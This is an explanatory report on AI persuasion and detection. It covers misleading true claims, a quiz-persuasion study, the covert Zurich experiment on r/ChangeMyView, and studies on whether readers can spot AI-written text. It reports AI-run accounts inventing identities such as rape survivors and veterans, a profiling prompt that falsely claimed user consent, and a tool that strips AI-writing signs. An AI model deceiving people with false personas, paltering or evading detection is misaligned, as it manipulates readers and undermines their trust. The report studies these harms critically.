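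### Misleading with accurate statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction cut the model's effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but made little difference when it argued against one.

Refusals explain part of the drop. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it by giving accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 7.6 points, which is 64 percent of the usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, but by these figures refusals account for only about two-fifths of it. Weaker arguments presumably account for most of the rest, although the theories the model was willing to argue for may also have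 been easier to defend with facts.

The model made few false claims but still made people more confident in theories that were almost all false. Even without the accuracy instruction, its persuasiveness did not depend on fabrication. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy ratings, almost the same as the overall average.

A model can mislead readers with true statements by picking suggestive facts, leaving out the context that would explain them, or putting them side by side so that readers draw a connection. Psychologists call this "paltering". For example, someone arguing for the chemtrails theory could correctly say that the US Army secretly sprayed zinc cadmium sulfide over American cities during the Cold War, and that the white trails behind aircraft can last for hours. Neither fact is evidence that today's trails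 are anything other than ice. Telling a model to be accurate seems to remove fabricated details more reliably than misleading true claims.

Misleading true claims are also common outside the laboratory. *RCMN* (2026), a framework and dataset for studying influential public statements, traces most misleading cases to problems such as unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission and lost context rather than fabrication. Misleading people with true claims, known as paltering, can also be more harmful than making unsupported ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared how much different techniques worsened users' decisions when an AI assistant advised them in a marketplace. Paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful at first, but paltering was clearly more harmful after the developers' usual training on human preferences.

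### When the truth has an advantage

Researchers can test more directly whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth than of falsehoods by using questions with known answers, because conspiracy theories and policy questions leave room for argument.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paired them with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent.

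This apparently large advantage for the truth could reflect what quiz takers already knew. If people working alone would get 71 percent right, Claude would have moved them by about 17 percentage points in either direction, with no advantage for the truth. Comparing Claude with human persuaders is more useful. Claude's lead over humans was 10.3 points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.5 points when arguing for right ones, though there was less room for a lead when nearly everyone chose the right answer.

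*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) took people's existing beliefs into account. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for whichever answer the researchers had chosen. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

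When the models disagreed with participants, arguing for the right answer made them more persuasive only if participants were already confident. Participants who were 50 percent confident were about as easy to move to a wrong answer as to a right one. With participants who were 90 percent confident, the models succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when they argued for the right answer. This was mainly because confident participants who were right were harder to talk out of their answer, while those who were wrong changed their minds almost as readily as unsure participants. But confidence alone is not much protection, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

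The advantage of true claims over false ones also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a hint that named the supposedly correct answer and gave no reasons. When they got no feedback on their answers, true hints changed their minds 25 percent of the time and false hints 32 percent. In full conversations, the figures were 81 and 48 percent. Having to give reasons can reveal that a claim is wrong. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 gave up that position in 54 percent of conversations. A forum comment falls somewhere between a hint and a conversation, because it gives reasons but most of its readers never question them.

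The truth may help human persuaders more than it helps models. In the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = .060). The human and AI gaps did not differ significantly (p = .271), so this evidence is only suggestive.

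Jones and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect, if it is real. Strong persuaders may be able to make any case sound convincing, while weaker ones depend more on having a good case. People may also find it hard to argue for something they believe is false. When human advisors had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time if the answer they argued for was true and 26 percent if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were much closer, at 56 and 43 percent.

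Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, and GPT-5 did so in about 5 percent. The human advisors' false statements included the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Nearly half of the GPT-5 conversations with false statements involved a question about shrinking the Earth to the size of a billiard ball, where GPT-5 tended to give a height for Everest that was several times too large.

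In the second experiment, where participants received no feedback on their answers, they noticed some of the errors but were persuaded almost as often. On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor was incorrect, they gave 4.0 to an advisor that had been wrong on the first four questions and 3.0 to one that had been right on all four. Yet on the fifth question, the advisor that had been wrong persuaded them 89 percent of the time, and the one that had been right 90 percent. In the first experiment, where participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. Even then, they could not tell whether the unreliable advisor was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

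### Practice, briefings and local knowledge

In these experiments, participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade about that subject, but people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice with an AI that corrects mistakes teaches people to spot falsehoods for themselves. In each of three sessions over a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of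 the fakes.

The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of this decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance. Participants showed no sign of having learned to spot fakes on their own.

Briefing people beforehand has a small benefit. In an experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a briefing widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims. Belief in true claims did not fall, so the briefing did not simply make people suspicious of everything.

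Local knowledge may help readers recognize true news without helping them spot fakes. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries to rate 20 articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Ten were real, and the other ten were versions that GPT-4o had altered to include false information. The researchers measured each rating's distance from the ideal answer as a percentage of the largest possible error. South Africans had a lower error than the others on the real articles (40 percent compared with 52 percent) but a higher one on the fakes (62 percent compared with 55 percent).

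Overall, the South Africans scored 51 percent and the others 53 percent. Someone who chose the middle of the scale every time would score 50. Converting the errors back into average ratings shows that both groups found the fakes slightly more believable than the real articles, by 3.49 to 3.41 among South Africans and 3.19 to 2.92 among the others. The South Africans' better score on real articles therefore seems to reflect greater trust in the news generally, an explanation Schlippe and colleagues also suggest. The study gives little reason to expect locals to catch invented details, though it was small and most participants were under 25.

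The way GPT-4o altered the articles may help explain why. One real article reported a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials. The fake version kept most of the story but added unnamed "government insiders" who said the accusations came from a grudge over a missed appointment. Even a well-informed local would have trouble ruling out this claim.

### What a reader can detect unaided

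A reader can catch an invented fact without looking it up if it conflicts with something they already know or with something else in the text. Someone who follows the MTA's budget may realize that the toll did not raise $900 million. The invented Halvorsen and Pruitt study is harder to catch, because nothing else in the reply contradicts it and few people know the research well enough to be sure that no such study exists. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the truth had an advantage among confident people, but that is unlikely to help here because hardly anyone has a confident belief about sales at 1,140 stores.

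To catch a misleading true claim, readers have to notice a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, and the text sometimes contains a clue. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a German newspaper's report that only half of the respondents to a poll considered the public broadcaster ARD's programs politically balanced, while 22 percent thought they leaned left. That leaves more than a quarter unaccounted for, so an attentive reader can tell that something is missing. The toll reply also contains a clue, because its traffic figure covers Manhattan below 60th Street while its deaths figure covers all of New York. A reader who notices the difference can ask what happened inside the zone.

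Such clues are easy to miss. When two members of Jones and colleagues' team independently labeled a sample of conversations, they agreed less about which ones contained misleading statements than about any other feature (0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They were looking for such statements and knew the right answers, which is usually not true of someone scrolling through a thread. Readers also tend to judge cherry-picked facts much less harshly than false claims, according to research cited in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*. A commenter caught using the citywide deaths figure will therefore probably lose less credibility than one caught inventing a study.

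## The undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Nearly all the experiments so far paid people to read or discuss an argument. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in real debates on r/ChangeMyView, without telling the people they were arguing with that the comments came from an AI. The researchers have stayed anonymous and reported their results only in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote before the experiment ended.

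The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that had about 3.8 million members at the time. Someone posts an opinion, and other users try to change that person's mind. Direct replies to the post must challenge some part of the opinion, but replies to other comments can agree with it. Posters who change their view give a delta (∆) to the comment that persuaded them, and each user's delta count appears next to their name.

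*Change My View?* (2026), a study of old threads from the forum, sorts deltas into full reversals, modified views and mere concessions, in which the poster grants a good point but keeps the opinion. The Zurich researchers illustrate the forum with a thread in which someone proposed higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter replied that English teachers would resent physics teachers for earning more. The comment contained no figures or sources, but the poster awarded it a delta and thanked the commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. A second commenter in the thread also received a delta.

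Delta rates count how often a poster acknowledged some change, however small, and leave out everyone who read the thread without commenting, so they are not comparable with the percentage-point shifts in earlier experiments.

### How the study worked

The researchers first used a model with web search to discard posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalization condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which the researchers had used another model to infer from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both of these conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o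 that they had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 10 to 20 minutes. One of the researchers read every comment to make sure it was not harmful, but this check did not ensure that it was true.

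The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 for the analysis.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
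| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The last two columns compare the AI with individual people. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

The researchers assigned posts to the three AI conditions at random, so the conditions are reasonably comparable. The personalized condition beat the generic one by about one point, which could easily be chance. This fits the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where personal data added very little. The community-aligned model did about half as well as the others, so imitating the forum's past winners seems to have been a poor strategy.

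### Reconciling the counts

Press reports give larger totals. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. The moderators later released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes this archive and counts 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads.

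These totals seem to cover everything the accounts posted, whereas the abstract gives one result per post and excludes the 583 deleted posts. The abstract may also exclude comments from the last part of the experiment, and the archive includes a few other forums. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 posts in the analysis produced roughly 70 deltas, so about half of the 137 deltas must have come from comments that the researchers did not analyze.

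### Testing "three to six times"

The researchers concluded that their AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but they based this on a weak comparison. Their arithmetic is correct, though the upper figure is slightly low (18.0 divided by 2.7 is 6.7).

The biggest problem is the human baseline, because the researchers randomized posts among AI conditions but did not randomly assign any to get a human comment. The baseline is the success rate of everyone who chose to reply, including people who wrote a hasty one-line reply or arrived after the poster had left. The researchers excluded replies further down the thread, and they credited a direct reply if a delta came at any point in the conversation it started. Without those choices, the gap would have looked larger. In *ARGUS* (2026), which uses the forum's threads from 2013 to 2015, only 1.1 percent of all comments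 won a delta. Against that figure, the AI would seem eight to sixteen times as persuasive as people.

Posts in that older dataset drew an average of 50 comments, and a poster can seriously consider only some of them. The AI replied early and at length, with a median of 226 words. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for how soon a comment arrived, but they don't mention a similar check for length or effort.

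The comparison with experts is more convincing, because the experts know the forum and want to win. The generic AI had a higher success rate than 96 percent of them. The experts' rates may count follow-up remarks as well as direct replies, which would make them too low. Still, it is plausible that AI can compete with skilled arguers, since Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI outperformed champion debaters in a properly randomized contest.

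The deleted posts, which made up 55 percent of the total, matter almost as much, and they were probably not a random selection. The forum requires posters to respond within three hours, so posts whose writers lost interest are more likely to disappear. The remaining posts would then come from people who were more engaged and perhaps readier to award a delta. This inflates the AI's advantage only if the researchers kept deleted posts in the human baseline, and they do not say whether they did. If they did, and if none of the deleted posts produced a delta for the AI, its overall success rate would be about 6.6 percent, or 2.4 times the baseline.

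Choosing the best of 16 drafts is less of a problem, because it is part of the system the researchers tested and anyone with access to a model could copy it. But someone who pastes a chatbot's first answer into a thread should not expect a 17 percent success rate. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also object that the study had no control for other bots, so some of the posters the AI persuaded may have been AI themselves.

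The forum is also unusually favorable to persuasion because its posters ask for counterarguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on people who had not asked for counterarguments. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

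This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). In a different group, a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued about the policy moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of opportunity was a large part of the reason. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would still be about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The chatbot made its case in passing, at most once per conversation, which is a weaker treatment than a 226-word rebuttal. Still, the Zurich accounts always had a willing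 opponent, so their success rates are a poor guide to how persuasive the same comments would be under a news story or in an ordinary political thread.

### Invented lives

Many of the AI comments claimed false identities or personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints one from a thread about sexual violence against men. The account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave his age, the woman's age and roughly how long ago it had happened. Another account criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder lists others that posed as a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

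Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all 1,532 comments in the archive. The model labeled 42.9 percent as claiming a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, 64.7 percent as appealing to personal experience, and 74.8 percent as citing an outside source, such as a law or a research report. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counterarguments made no such claim to authority. The comparison is approximate because the human comments came from other threads. The labels also don't show whether the cited sources exist.

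A language model has no childhood or job, so the personal experiences it describes as its own are fabricated. They are harder to expose than the Halvorsen and Pruitt study in the toll reply, because failing to find a study is at least weak evidence that it was invented. A stranger couldn't find any trace of a private person's assault twenty years ago, and on a pseudonymous forum there isn't even a name to look up, so a failed search is not evidence that the story is false.

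Asking questions doesn't help much either. Demanding proof from someone who says they were raped is cruel if the story is true, and most people would rather not risk it. If someone did ask, the model could supply more details just as easily. Fact-checking software also has difficulty, because a claim like "I was 15 and she was 22" is as specific as a statistic but can't be looked up.

A reader might catch the lie only by checking the account's history and noticing, for example, that its user claims to be a veteran in one thread and a surrogate mother in another.

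It is unclear how much the invented personal histories contributed to the results. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that won deltas with those that did not, and the archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to. Storytelling did not help in the 2025 experiments, but those participants may have discounted a story from an AI, whereas the forum's users thought that a person was confiding in them. Human commenters can lie about themselves too, but honest ones can draw only on their own experience, which will often be irrelevant to the subject, while the AI could invent relevant experience for every post.

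Even with a perfect baseline, the study's headline result would have measured the effect of arguments combined with false testimony, not how well an AI persuades when it sticks to facts and reasoning.

### What Reddit's filters caught

The researchers report that no user ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments. This is not strong evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum has strict rules about civility and someone who suspected a bot might well have moved on without accusing anybody. If any user did recognize the accounts as AI, that did not stop the experiment.

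Reddit's own systems did better. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed. This fits the moderators' public announcement, which named 13 accounts, the number left after those removals, according to Ho (2025) in the *Washington Post*. A Reddit spokesperson also said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

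The researchers attributed the 21 removals to Reddit's automated spam filters, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's story. They described the accounts as "shadowbanned", meaning the accounts could keep posting but other users could no longer see what they posted. If any of those hidden comments were among the 478 results, the AI's success rate would be too low, a bias in the opposite direction from the others.

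Reddit caught these accounts without knowing about the experiment. Spam filters generally rely on how an account behaves, including its age, its connections to other accounts and the timing of its posts. It is not publicly known which of these signals gave the Zurich accounts away, but their activity had noticeable patterns. They answered new posts after similar delays, half of their comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and they almost never commented twice in the same thread.

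The experiment therefore suggests that an account's behavior can reveal that it is AI-run even when its text does not, but it does not show how well this kind of detection works in general. The filters caught 21 of 34 accounts, a true positive rate of 62 percent, but we cannot judge whether that is good without knowing how many human accounts they wrongly restricted. The accounts that got through could still win deltas for months. Reddit has since said that it is improving its automated tools and doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

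### The ethics dispute

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the community about the experiment on April 26. They objected that the study broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, that it profiled people without their consent, and that the bots had impersonated rape survivors and members of minorities. They also argued that the team had switched from general arguments about values to personalized ones without a new ethics review. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication of the research.

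404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling instructions, in which the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, which they had not, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands of the university and the researchers.

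The researchers defended the study by noting that they had reviewed every comment for harm and saying that telling users about the AI would have made the experiment impossible. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologized, but thought the subject important enough to justify breaking them. According to Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions*, they also called the study low-risk and pointed out that malicious actors could already do the same on a larger scale.

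The Zurich team did not warn individual posters because the experiment needed secrecy, but they could still have asked the moderators beforehand. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. OpenAI had tested its models without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's threads and paying testers to rate the replies. That method cannot show whether a real poster would change their mind, which the Zurich team wanted to know, but it could have answered part of their question.

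The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. It still considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable, and it said that blocking publication would be disproportionate. As criticism grew, the university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before similar experiments.

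Other researchers were harsher. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, told *The Atlantic*, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the experiment was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. She and others also worried that the uproar would make it harder to do legitimate research on how AI influences people.

The researchers then issued a fuller apology, decided not to publish, and told the community that they had permanently stopped using the data. The abstract survives because Retraction Watch downloaded a copy before public access ended. Outsiders can still read most of the comments in the moderators' archive. However, they cannot recalculate the 18 percent because they cannot see which condition each comment belonged to or how the researchers handled the deleted posts.

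## Whether readers can recognise AI-written text

The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on r/ChangeMyView questioned who wrote the team's comments, but those users had no particular reason to wonder. Even in experiments that ask people directly whether a human or an AI wrote a text, most do little better than guessing.

### Early experiments

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people to each judge whether five stories, news articles or recipes were written by a human or an AI. When human texts were mixed with texts by GPT-2, a model from 2019, people were right 57.9 percent of the time. With its successor GPT-3, accuracy fell to 49.9 percent, no better than chance. Participants in the GPT-3 groups labelled about two-thirds of the texts human, although only half were. The best of three short training exercises raised accuracy to only 55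 percent.

The participants often gave the same reason for opposite verdicts. For example, some took spelling mistakes as proof that a machine had written the text, and others took them as proof that a person had.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants judged whether the texts were AI-written with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, even when the researchers paid them for correct answers or told them after each answer whether it was right. But participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some mistaken rules about which cues reveal AI writing.

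Participants tended to attribute grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs to machines, although all three were more common in the human texts. They also took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither was reliable. Two of their cues, nonsense and repetition, did work, and a rule based only on those would have been right 58.8 percent of the time. Drawing on the participants' habits, the researchers then trained software to pick out AI-written profiles that people would think were human. New participants judged 65.7 percent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the human-written profiles.

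### Recent studies and the human default

Newer studies also mostly find that readers can't reliably recognise AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above chance. One came from 576 readers of Hungarian stories, who were right 66 percent of the time. The other came from a study in which 21 women chatted with a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not know. In the study whose setting was most like a forum, 565 people in the US tried to tell bots from humans by their social media posts and did about as well as chance.

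The count of two in 24 somewhat understates people's ability to recognise AI-written text. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one judged, so a study with few judges could hardly ever count as clearly above chance. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme recognised 97 and 99 percent of the AI-written statements, but their result did not count.

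Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate whether a machine or a human wrote each short news text and, on a separate scale, whether the news was fake or legitimate. Over 2,318 judgments, human and machine texts received similar authorship scores (p = .38). However, about 98 percent of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments were spread evenly across the texts, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

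People also use AI to rewrite their own drafts. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants judged one original and three rewritten posts. Of the 856 judgments, 49.1 percent were correct, 37.7 percent were wrong, and 13.2 percent were "don't know". Participants identified 67.3 percent of the human posts but only 43.0 percent of the AI-altered ones.

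Assuming by default that a person wrote a post produces this kind of gap. A reader who can't tell the difference at all and calls two-thirds of posts human out of habit will be right about two-thirds of the human posts and one-third of the machine posts. The LinkedIn participants called 49 percent of the posts human, when only a quarter were. Assuming a human author is sensible where people write nearly all text, but it leads to more mistakes as the share of machine text grows.

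Habit does not explain the whole result, however. Participants labeled 43 percent of the altered posts as AI but only 22 percent of the originals, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. This is less apparent in the overall score because three-quarters of the posts were altered, and participants found those harder to identify. With equal numbers of each, the same rates would have given about 55 percent correct. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration, but their figures better support the conclusion that readers can barely detect it. With only six originals, the result may also depend on those particular posts.

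Telling the models not to sound like AI did not help. Participants flagged 44.6 percent of those posts as AI-written, compared with 38.7 percent when the models were told only to refine the text. Human writers may be slightly better at not sounding like AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people wrote arguments for or against a position, some of them after a warning about AI detection. When judges compared a warned writer's text with an unwarned writer's, they picked the warned writer's as the human one 54 percent of the time.

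### Frequent users as judges

Some people are far better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, hired nine freelancers to read nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

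All nine readers judged a first batch of 60 articles. The four who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 56.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The five who often used models for writing caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the human ones.

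These five then judged four more batches, for a total of 300 articles. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers had the articles in one batch paraphrased. For another batch, they gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the judges used and told it to avoid them.

| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles caught when o1-pro avoided known clues |
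|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

Working alone, the judges correctly classified 79 to 96 percent of the articles, averaging 91 percent. Their majority vote was correct on 299 of 300. Voting helped because the judges looked for different things and so made different mistakes. Judge 3, for example, took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used plenty of both.

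The judges explained every verdict, mentioning vocabulary in 53.1 percent of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9 percent, grammar and punctuation in 24.8 percent, originality in 23.7 percent and the style of quotations in 22.3 percent. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The frequent users also knew that flawless grammar suggests AI-written text, whereas the inexperienced readers took it as a sign of human writing. When the frequent users wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because its author had used a word like "delve".

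One participant stood out in a small trial, and Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Five people chosen this way are enough to show that some frequent AI users can recognise AI-written text, but not how many can.

It is also unclear how well they would do with forum comments, about which Russell and colleagues make no claims. The toll reply, for example, contains no quotations, and a reader has only a few sentences to notice a repeated pattern. Most commenters also write less carefully than professional journalists, which might make a polished machine reply easier to spot or might just lead readers to suspect everyone who writes well. Most forums also could not afford five paid opinions on every comment. The researchers paid $2 per article per judge, and they say that manual review cannot keep up with forum moderation.

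Knowledge of what models overuse also goes out of date, partly because people publish it. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of signs of AI writing, and a popular tool called Humanizer turns this list into instructions for removing the signs from a text (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Contextuality and Contradictions*).

### Judging as a group

A forum can also pool its members' opinions. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI post photos, videos, digital art and audio, and others debate whether AI made them. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and is testing the group. After 12 hours, a bot scores the group's overall opinion from the comments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared this score with the submitter's answer for 285 posts and found that the group was right 72.3 percent of the time. Calling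 every post real would have been right 58 percent of the time.

Unlike the LinkedIn readers, the group mistook real posts for AI more often than the reverse, wrongly flagging 55 real posts and missing 24 AI ones. People who visit a forum about spotting AI expect to find AI posts there. Over the year, the group became more likely to flag real posts and apparently better at catching AI ones, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

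Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66 percent of the time. When at least four people gave reasons, their majority was right 85 percent of the time, but there were only 27 such posts. When three people gave reasons, their majority was right on 45 percent of 20 posts. Unlike Russell and colleagues' judges, these commenters could read one another's opinions, so an early mistake could spread.

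It is uncertain how much of this applies to text, because commenters mostly cited visual details such as distorted hands or impossible backgrounds. Only 3.9 percent of the reasoned comments mentioned looking for the original source, but 20.6 percent of the bot's summaries of group discussions did, which suggests that one person's search can influence a whole thread. For a forum comment, the nearest equivalent to looking for the source is reading the account's history.

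### False accusations

Even when readers have some skill, most of the comments they flag as AI-written can be human. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 comments are AI-written. A reader who performed like the LinkedIn participants would flag 43 of those and about 202 of the 900 human comments, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. At the average rates of Russell and colleagues' five skilled judges, a reader would flag about 87 AI comments and 50 human ones, so more than a third would still be wrong. Real readers don't judge every comment and may speak up only when they feel sure, but the inexperienced freelancers also felt sure of their judgments.

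Whether text looks AI-written also depends on where it appears. Morgenstern and colleagues studied 74 surveys of students in Vermont and 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the editors complained of text that was too enthusiastic or promotional. Both groups were suspicious of writing that broke the norms of the setting, since friends expect feeling in a conversation and an encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral. The study did not check whether the suspicions were correct. A careful reply with several statistics might attract suspicion on a casual forum just for being careful.

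Some people's ordinary style puts them at greater risk of being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 percent of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Detection software may have prompted some of these accusations. A falsely accused forum user has even less chance of clearing their name, because nobody in the thread has seen them write.

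Readers who call a text AI-generated may not mean that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4 percent of 863 critical Amazon reviews, but often used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or generic. Dibia gives more weight to cases in which several reviewers independently cite something concrete, such as an author who does not seem to exist.

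Accusing someone of using AI can also be a debating tactic. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange in which one person answers another's argument with "this feels very chatgpt", and asked why the person said this. Some students pointed to the dashes, while others thought the person wanted to dismiss the argument without answering it. Replying this way to an accurate figure avoids addressing it and may lead other readers to discount it.

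### Whether recognizing a machine protects the reader

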